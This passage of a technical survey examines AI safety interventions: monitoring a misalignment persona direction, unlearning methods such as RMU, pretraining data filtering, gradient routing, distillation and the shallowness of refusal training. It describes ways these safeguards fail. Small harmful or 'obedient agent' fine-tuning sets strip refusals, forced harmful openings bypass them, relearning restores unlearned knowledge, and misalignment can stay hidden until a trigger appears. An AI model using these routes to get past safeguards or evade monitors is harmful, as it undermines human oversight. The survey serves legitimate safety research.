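A monitor that watches one direction can rule out misalignment only if misalignment never develops without activity along that direction. Wang and colleagues found that the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Activation also increased when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their test of the model's answers still found no misalignment. This is good evidence that the feature can give an early warning, but weaker evidence that a model is safe when activation stays low, because the team selected the feature using models they already knew misbehaved.

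Drake and Eberstadt's results show how such a monitor could fail. On a set of ordinary answers, the activations of their misaligned insecure-code model had moved slightly away from the persona direction, so an alarm triggered only by movement towards it would have missed that model. Comparing it with a model trained on secure code would have worked better, because the secure-code model had moved even further away.

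Ablation after training removed only about half of the misaligned answers in one study and a third in the other. Nadaf also edited a model's weights to remove the subspace, but the edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same injected dose as the unedited one. Further training worked better for Wang and colleagues, who reduced misaligned answers to 0.1% by fine-tuning their misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, although some bad behaviours in a broader test did not fully return to normal.

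To prevent misalignment, a developer could try ablating the direction during training, but would have to check both how the finished model behaves and whether it still learned its task. The steering results suggest that not every push away from the direction will help. Drake and Eberstadt used a method that doesn't require finding a direction. They added a note to the training examples that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, and misaligned answers fell from about 5% to 0 of 800 in each of three runs. This result covers only the questions they asked. Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a prompt contains the right trigger.

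## Unlearning hazardous knowledge

Interventions on a trained model can hide knowledge as well as misbehaviour. Some of the text that language models learn from could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or abilities. It is appealing for safety because even a jailbroken model would have nothing dangerous to reveal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) gives examples of abilities that developers might want to remove, such as helping someone make biological and chemical agents or find software vulnerabilities.

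The usual test of unlearning is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, of which 1,273 are on biology. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to check that the model still knows other things.

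### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It fine-tunes a model on a "forget" set of hazardous text and a "retain" set of ordinary text. Write $M_\theta(t)$ for the model's activation at a chosen layer when it processes word $t$, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for the original model's activation at the same point. RMU minimises

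$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length one, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards one fixed, meaningless point. The second keeps activations on other text where they were.

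Suppose activations have two dimensions and $c\,u$ is (0, 10). Before training, questions about two different viruses might produce the activations (3, 1) and (1, 4), and later layers use the difference to pick an answer. After training, both questions produce roughly (0, 10), so the later layers no longer have that difference to use. A question about cooking still produces the same activations as before.

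RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without lowering MMLU scores much, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes. But its formula doesn't require the model to lose any facts. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) describes RMU as behaving like a switch. It is very sensitive to certain keywords, and once it detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations for the rest of the prompt. RMU also trains only some of the lower layers, so the other layers keep their original weights and any knowledge stored in them.

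### Three claims about an unlearned model

A developer who reports that a model has unlearned something could mean any of three things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The model does not state the knowledge | It answers ordinary questions correctly more often than guessing would allow |
| Nobody can recover the knowledge at or below a stated cost | One recovery within that cost |
| The model matches one that never had the knowledge | Any reliable difference between the two |

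Low WMDP accuracy is necessary for the second claim, because if the model answers well when asked, recovering the knowledge takes no effort. It is also necessary for the third, because a model that never had the knowledge would do badly on the questions. But it isn't sufficient for either claim, since a model could know every answer and still score about 25% by always choosing option A.

Even for the first claim, the benchmark tests only multiple-choice answers. An unlearned model might fail these questions but still answer them in its own words. Some models show the opposite pattern, refusing open questions but answering the same ones as multiple choice.

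A "low" score also needs a baseline. A model that had never read about weapons could still use ordinary biology to rule out some of the wrong options, and might score 35%. If the unlearned model scores 26%, it doesn't match that model, even though 26% looks like the better result. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues more generally that lower scores on forgotten material are not always better.

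### Relearning tests and the control they need

A relearning test briefly retrains the unlearned model to see how fast the knowledge returns. Someone who spoke French as a child usually relearns it faster than a beginner learns it, even after forgetting nearly every word. Similarly, fast relearning suggests that some trace of the knowledge remained in the model's weights.

The choice of retraining text matters a great deal, because a model retrained on the answers to the test questions may simply be learning them for the first time. Two studies from 2024 avoided this problem. Łucki and colleagues found that a brief retraining nearly restored an RMU model's score on the WMDP biology questions, even when the text was unrelated to the subject. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that nobody could infer from the first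 set. For knowledge that the models had learned in their original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining text did not contain the answers in either study, so both results are strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. They also refuted the second claim, with little effort, for the methods tested.

The inference is safer if the experimenter also gives the same retraining to a control model that never had the knowledge, and compares the two models. In this invented example, the unlearned model gives the same result in both cases, but the control gives different results.

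| Accuracy | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 26% | 55% |
| Control, case 1 | 26% | 30% |
| Control, case 2 | 26% | 54% |

In case 1, about 25 of the 29 points the unlearned model gained came from knowledge it still had. In case 2, almost all 29 came from the retraining itself, perhaps because it covered the answers or improved the model's handling of multiple-choice questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) includes both precautions in its definition of the problem. It requires that the retraining text not overlap with the target content, and it compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted data, which ideally would not recover that content. The unlearned models tended to recover it.

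Slow relearning, like low benchmark accuracy, is necessary but not sufficient. The third claim requires it because a model that matched the control would relearn no faster than the control. But the knowledge might still return quickly with other text, other training settings or no training at all.

### Collapse that looks like resistance

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has badly damaged it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied the same fixed-budget relearning attack to 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each treated with a different unlearning method. They measured how much accuracy each copy regained on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

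| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Large on hazardous text, small on general text | 5, including RMU | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| General collapse | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

On the relearning test alone, the first and third groups look equally resistant. The models in the first group regained no knowledge because they had lost none. The models in the third group had become very bad at predicting any text. Even on general text, their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) had risen roughly 100- to 1,000-fold.

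The model unlearned with RMU regained 27.4 points of accuracy, which seems to be everything RMU had removed. One of the collapsed models had lost 55% of its original accuracy and was answering at about chance. If chance is 25%, the original accuracy was about 56%, so RMU's 48% cut had removed about 27 points.

The attack therefore refutes any claim that RMU's effect on this model survives a modest amount of retraining. It is weaker evidence about the third claim, because all 11 copies began as the same Llama model and none could serve as the control. Other results in the study are more relevant. RMU also cut accuracy by 28% on MMLU questions about virology, college biology and computer security, which it was supposed to leave alone. A model whose training had left out only the hazardous material would presumably still do well on those questions.

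Ataee and Triantafillou propose detecting collapse from a model's weights. They measure how sensitive the model's predictions on a text are to small changes in each weight, then calculate how much unlearning altered that pattern. For RMU, the pattern changed by 7.1% on hazardous text and 0.2% on general text. For gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly, it changed by 4.2% and 15.3%. A large change on general text suggests that apparent resistance is really damage, though in this case an ordinary test of general knowledge suggested the same.

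The change on hazardous text also predicted how much accuracy the models regained, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across the 11 models. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a method that barely alters the model leaves little accuracy to regain. Dividing the accuracy regained by the accuracy lost would give a fairer comparison.

### Slower recovery

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning last by finding the parts of the model that matter most. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) patched activations in both directions between hazardous questions and matched harmless ones to give each component a necessity score and a sufficiency score. Their method, LOCUS, adds the two scores and edits a small share of the weights in the highest-ranked components.

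On the open model Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on general tests. Gradient ascent reached a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4%. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from chance. If a model reliably answers a fraction $k$ of the questions correctly and picks at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. By that formula, the original model reliably answered about 49% of the questions, and the LOCUS version still reliably answered about 19%.

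Das and Roy started the recovery tests with each unlearning method at about the same accuracy, 40%. In one test they steered the model's activations with increasing strength, and in the other they briefly retrained the model on the hazardous subject. Accuracy rose for every method. Under weak steering, the methods' recovery curves were hard to tell apart. Under stronger steering, and later in retraining, LOCUS recovered more slowly than the methods that recovered most, but its accuracy still rose substantially. Das and Roy describe this as "delayed rather than prevented recovery".

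This experiment is useful because models that started with the same benchmark score differed in how easily the knowledge came back. It compares unlearning methods only with each other, so it does not show how far LOCUS is from a model that never had the knowledge.

Recovery may have remained possible because the measured effect was only partly localised. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of components accounted for about 58% of it, and the rest was spread across the network. Adding the necessity and sufficiency scores may also hide redundancy, since a component can rank highly on sufficiency alone.

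### A secret that returned after one training step

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a four-layer model, small enough to study closely, to complete a prompt with a secret. It then did so with a probability of essentially 1. Editing the single attention head most responsible cut the probability to about 0.0001. When they retrained the edited model on the secret itself, the probability passed 0.90 after one step.

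Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one step of retraining "was not removed". They may be right, but this test is weak evidence. The unedited model, which still had the secret, took two steps in the same test, so differences this small mean little. They also report no control for this test. A model that had never seen the secret might also learn it in a few steps, because the retraining text was the secret.

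Their second test did have a control. They retrained the models for 50 steps on background text that never mentioned the secret. The unedited model gave the secret a probability of 0.99998 after the first step. The edited model stayed below 0.0026 throughout, and a model with random weights stayed below 0.016. In this better-controlled test, the edited model looked just like one that never had the secret, so whether the secret "comes back" depends on which retraining the experimenter chooses.

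### Looking for suppressed knowledge in activations

The model's activations provide the evidence that something remained. Rupa and Andy trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell prompts whose endings the model had memorised from prompts whose endings it had not. They tested it each time on a prompt they had left out of its training. In a version of the small model with nine secrets, a weight edit cut the probability of reciting them from 0.978 to 0.00008, but the probe still classified every prompt correctly.

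Unlike the one-step test, this experiment had a control model that had never stored a fixed ending for any prompt. The probe's best accuracy on this clean model was 66%. Rupa and Andy then trained the memorising model to imitate the clean model's outputs. The retrained model stopped reciting the secrets and predicted other text equally well, but the probe still reached 92% accuracy on it. The two models behaved alike but differed internally, which refutes the third claim for this small model.

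The probe shows that the activations still mark certain prompts as memorised, but not that anyone could extract the secrets. A model may not use that mark when it recites. Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe relied on in Pythia-70M, a small model trained on ordinary text, and the model still recited memorised text almost as well as before.

Probe results can also mislead in the other direction. After Rupa and Andy applied their own erasure method to Pythia-70M, a newly trained probe misclassified every held-out text. An auditor might take 0% accuracy as proof of erasure, but a probe that finds nothing should score about 50%, and reversing this probe's answers makes all of them correct.

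Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, look for knowledge of a whole subject. They take a question $q_i$ that names the subject and a paraphrase $a_i$ with the identifying details removed, and subtract the activations:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i).$$

These differences should point in similar directions from one question to the next if a model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The team compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about fictional authors invented for a benchmark, so no model could have read about them. The measures of scatter separated the two subjects in all ten models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion weights. Invented subjects are an easy substitute for a model that never had the knowledge, but they differ from Harry Potter in more than whether the model has read about them.

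The team then applied five unlearning methods to three of the models, targeting Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare, and tried to recover the knowledge with four kinds of attack. Attacks that put related examples in the prompt recovered less from models with more scatter after unlearning. The rank correlation was −0.51 across about 45 unlearned models, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the rankings. Different measures were better predictors for other attacks, and Peleg and colleagues report that even the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. Scatter could help to decide which models to examine first, but low recoverability under one attack does not imply low recoverability under another. The study did not test hazardous subjects, which may be harder to separate from ordinary science than Harry Potter is from the rest of literature.

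### Whether to call it unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should use it only when the goal is a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one trained on the training data $D$ with a specified set of documents $F$ removed. WMDP specifies no such set and tests only whether a model does worse on certain questions, so on their account it measures the suppression of a capability. They class methods like RMU, which distort activations, as obfuscation.

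Part of their complaint is that methods are compared unfairly. If success means failing to answer, methods that block answers will score best, whatever knowledge remains in the weights. They also point out that "forget how to make bombs" leaves open how much chemistry the model should forget too, which is a policy choice that no training set can settle. They want researchers who claim unlearning to compare their model with a retrained one or, if retraining is too expensive, with a stated substitute such as a smaller retrained model.

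Their definition suits requests to delete private or copyrighted documents better than requests to remove knowledge about weapons. As they acknowledge, a model retrained without $F$ may still give the same answers if the information also appears elsewhere in the data. Perfect unlearning in their sense is therefore not sufficient for safety, because the model may still have the hazardous knowledge.

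Yoon, Jun and No accept that suppressing answers may be enough where the only aim is to control what a model outputs. People who use a model through a company's website cannot retrain it or edit its activations, so they cannot carry out the attacks in the relearning results. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) agree only in part. In their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, suppression is sufficient against casual users who can only send prompts, but not against determined ones who search systematically for prompts that work. They set true forgetting as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, but found no method that reliably achieves it.

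That minimum is probably too strict. If recovering the knowledge from an unlearned model is as hard as teaching it to an ordinary model, or finding it without AI, the unlearned model adds no danger. A safety argument can rest on the second claim, as long as the stated difficulty is at least what attackers would face elsewhere. For a model that anyone can download, the tests must include retraining, and RMU has failed them. For a model offered only through a company's service, suppression could be enough if it withstands determined prompting, the weights stay secret and the company does not let customers fine-tune the model.

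## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of training

Since retraining can undo unlearning, some developers try to keep a model from ever learning hazardous knowledge. They filter the text used in pretraining, the model's original training. The case for filtering is an inability argument that rests on three claims of necessity.

1. The model cannot help to cause the harm unless its weights hold the hazardous knowledge.
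2. The weights can gain that knowledge only from hazardous documents.
3. A document enters the training data only if it is harmless, because the filter catches the rest.
4. Therefore the model will not help to cause the harm.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The models differed mainly in how the team had filtered the training text.

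The filter had two stages. The team used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. The rest were flagged and could go to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous documents from ordinary biology. For the most heavily filtered model, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, even though many were harmless. A milder version used the classifier to restore some flagged documents in the last part of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

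Always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version that never shows the model the options together and instead measures how probable it finds each one. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss of ability outside biology.

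The team then retrained the models on hazardous biology. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly revived the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out rather than only suppressing it.

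Even so, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 10,000-step retraining run would cost only about $50 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle, and note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

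Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Hazardous knowledge in the weights is therefore not necessary for answering questions about hazardous topics.

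Filtering the training data controls what a model learns in training, but it doesn't control what a model with search tools can look up later, because a search puts text from the web into the model's prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person can also find any information that a model finds by searching, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a project that requires finding dozens of papers, combining them and correcting mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would manage such a project, since its questions required little more than reading. A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same search tool and compare how much each helps with a long task.

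Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail the questions even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

### Documents the filter misses

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, filtering the data for only one model in each pair. Filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since chance is 25%, the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model scored above chance. It caused no significant drop in scores on tests of science, general knowledge, maths, prose or code.

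The remaining 5.8 points could come from hazardous documents that the filter missed, from harmless documents that imply the answers, or from tricks such as picking the longest option. Comparing two models cannot separate these explanations. The team did not test whether retraining or prompting would restore the lost knowledge.

The experiment also showed that a classifier's test score can be a poor guide to how well it filters training data. A large model following written instructions was the best at identifying hazardous documents in testing, but when the team added it as a second check, the resulting filter slightly increased accuracy on the hazardous questions. A language model had written the test documents, and the team suspects that real training text is different.

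Even an accurate classifier can miss many hazardous documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of its targets, while more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. At that catch rate, a training set with 100,000 hazardous documents would still contain 2,000 of them after filtering.

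Hazardous passages can also appear in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a safe stand-in for hazardous knowledge. With medical documents removed, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. With only medical tokens removed, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Scores in biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep, fell slightly.

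Rathi and Radford then added random errors to the classifier's labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text can make up for a poor classifier, but it also weakens the model's other abilities.

Their retraining results suggest that filtering does not always protect as well as *Deep Ignorance* found. To regain its medical knowledge, the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model unlearned with RMU, while the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as much as the RMU model.

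Some developers do not yet filter for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content and leaves detection of "individual harms" to future work.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach trains the model on hazardous text but controls which weights store what it learns. Training normally updates every weight after each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block those updates in chosen weights for chosen text. A developer can let hazardous documents change only a small set of weights, then set those weights to zero after training. The developer plans this ablation in advance and designs the training to make the removed weights necessary for the hazardous knowledge.

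This approach tolerates missed documents better than a filter does, because once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change them too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the model. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it for the model to learn from.

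They also trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. For any given level of general ability, their method removed more biology than filtering did. It reduced general knowledge about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would. They then retrained the models until each predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did.

| How the team removed biology | Retraining steps to recover it |
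|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Reserved weights, set to zero | 350 |

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each hazardous subject its own removable module, so that a developer can switch virology on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. In models with 800 million weights, their method, GRAM, nearly matched training separate models on filtered data, both on the subjects removed and on those kept. Filtering took five times as much training compute, because each of the five combinations of subjects needed its own model. General ability fell slightly in a test on children's stories, where the GRAM model did as well as an unfiltered model 94% of the way through training, and the filtered model did as well as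 one 96% of the way through.

GRAM's advantage over filtering was larger when half the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, the filtered models then did as well as an unfiltered model that was 85% of the way through training, while the GRAM models did as well as one that was 60% of the way through. But the team's retraining test used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect more retraining to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any production model.

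### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer can also start with an ordinary trained model, unlearn the hazardous knowledge, and train a new model to imitate the result. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* why it matters that the imitating model is new. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained two more to imitate the English-only model. One of these started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights.

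A copy of the bilingual model and a model that started from random weights both learned to imitate the English-only model almost perfectly. When the team retrained them on Korean, the copy learned much faster, while the model that started from random weights learned at about the same speed as the English-only model. Behaving like a model that never had the knowledge is therefore not sufficient for lacking it.

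In practice, developers have no model to imitate that never learned the hazardous knowledge, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models instead. Distilling these into fresh models made the lost abilities much harder to relearn. To use less compute, they also tried partly scrambling an unlearned model's weights and then training it to behave as it had before the scrambling. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model with 60–80% of the compute.

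The method was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion weights. It made WMDP knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Some other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. They had no filtered version of Gemma for comparison.

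Distillation removes the need to find every hazardous document, but it depends on the unlearned model's outputs passing none of the hazardous knowledge to the new model.

### Working out facts from harmless text

Even a perfect filter might fail if a model can infer the missing facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a model that was fine-tuned only on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and could then identify the city as Paris. This shows that such inference is possible, but not that it often defeats a filter, since the researchers gave many clues about one simple fact to a model that had already learned about Paris. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in practice.

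Maiwald and colleagues provide more direct evidence from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viruses. Filtering clearly worsened these predictions in their largest model, which has 3 billion weights, but did not worsen predictions for non-viral proteins. Larger filtered models still did better on viral proteins than smaller ones, but they gained only about 36% as much from the increase in size as unfiltered models did. They must have learned this from non-viral proteins, some of which closely resembled viral ones. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less.

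Precise facts are probably easier to keep out of a model than general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not consistently make models more resistant to harmful retraining. They suggest this is because a scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, while a model can be rude without any specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

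### Which claim has the best support

The best-supported claim is that models get specialised knowledge mostly, rather than only, from specialised documents. Removing those documents lowered performance in language and protein models, and the loss grew with model size in three of the studies. However, the largest model in the 2026 language-model experiments described here had 5 billion weights, fewer than the 6.9 billion in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

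Researchers have tested the filter less thoroughly. They can measure how many labelled documents it catches, but these may not resemble the hazardous text it misses. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the subject, but acknowledges that the model can still learn from documents the filter misses.

The least-tested claim is that the harm requires the model to have hazardous knowledge in its weights. These studies measured how well models answered questions or predicted text and proteins, not how much a filtered model would help someone trying to cause harm. In the closest test, the filtered models used the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt.

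## Safety fine-tuning

Filtering keeps hazardous knowledge out of a model, whereas safety fine-tuning leaves it in and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the example refusal, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token after reading the request and the refusal so far. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 as the opening word, that token adds 2.3 to the total. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1, so training pushes the probability up.

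Preference training uses comparisons instead. Suppose a model writes two replies to a request for help with fraud, a refusal and a workable plan, and a person marks the refusal as better. One method trains a second model to predict such judgements, then rewards the first model for replies that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. None of these methods requires the model to lose the ability to write the plan.

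Researchers make four different claims about the result.

| Claim | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is safe on tested inputs | Training is sufficient within the test | A harmful answer in the test |
| The model is safe on all inputs | Training is sufficient for every input | A harmful answer to any input |
| The model stays safe after someone changes it | Training is sufficient under modification | Harmful answers after the change |
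| Certain weights or opening tokens produce the safe behaviour | Those parts are necessary | Safe behaviour without them |

### Refusals that a little training removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether models stay safe after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat, then gave them 330 harmful requests. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how often answers got the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

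| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedient-agent examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged them. Alpaca and Dolly are public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful, so a developer with no bad intentions could do the same damage. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data only lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 22.1%.

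Later studies confirmed the effect but found that its size varies widely. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination. Harmful compliance rose in all four combinations, but in the most extreme case, models that differed only in their random seed complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. The team also trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less harm. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not sufficient to weaken safety, and the content of the new answers matters.

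Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until neither gave any harmful answers on their test. After they fine-tuned every weight on 100 Alpaca examples, the models gave harmful answers to 60% to 86% of the requests. Training a small add-on with LoRA instead led to much lower rates of 11% and 24.5% for the two Llama versions and 2.5% or less for Qwen. With 5,000 examples, the LoRA rates were between 17% and 59%.

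Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training even without examples whose effect on the weights conflicts with that training, though such examples make the damage worse. Some researchers had blamed the damage on a few unusual examples of this kind. Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least. One Llama version then gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 83% after fine-tuning on random examples.

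*TamperBench* (2026) used a standardised set of attacks on model weights to test defences against fine-tuning, and found that those added during safety training were also largely unsuccessful.

### The opening words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for this fragility. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If safety training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.001 but leaves that of the rest at 0.9, the model will almost never produce the harmful reply on its own, but will usually complete it if someone else supplies the opening.

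Ordinary safety training could easily change mainly the first few tokens of a model's replies. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful replies that preference training would penalise. Qi and colleagues found that the predictions of models with and without safety training differed most over the first few tokens of a harmful reply.

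They then controlled the opening directly.

| Model and opening | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B without safety training | 68.6% |
| The same model, starting from "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, with safety training | 0% |
| The same model, starting from 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% |

In the model with no safety training, a refusal opening was nearly sufficient for a harmless reply. The safety-trained model's own opening was necessary for about 57% of its safe replies, and the rest stayed safe even when a different opening was forced. The 57% figure may be too high, because the forced opening both removed the refusal and gave the model the start of a harmful answer to continue.

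Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful examples while holding their predictions for the first five tokens close to the originals. Llama-2 Chat then gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In this attack, a large change to the opening tokens seems to be necessary for most of the damage. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need this change. It trains a model on harmless requests to refuse first and then comply, which gets past defences that act only on the opening. After this training, a refusal at the start is not sufficient for a safe reply.

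Safety training also need not concentrate its effect in the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 Chat on a further 256 harmful requests, and half the training replies began harmfully and then turned into refusals. The rate of harmful answers after a 40-token harmful opening fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. An attack that adds an optimised string to the request still worked 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 almost three times as much as standard preference training did.

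A model can also detect harm internally without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful reply goes on, even though the model keeps writing. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the concentration of safety alignment in the opening tokens to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and argues that this tendency also creates weaknesses later in the reply.

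### A small share of the weights

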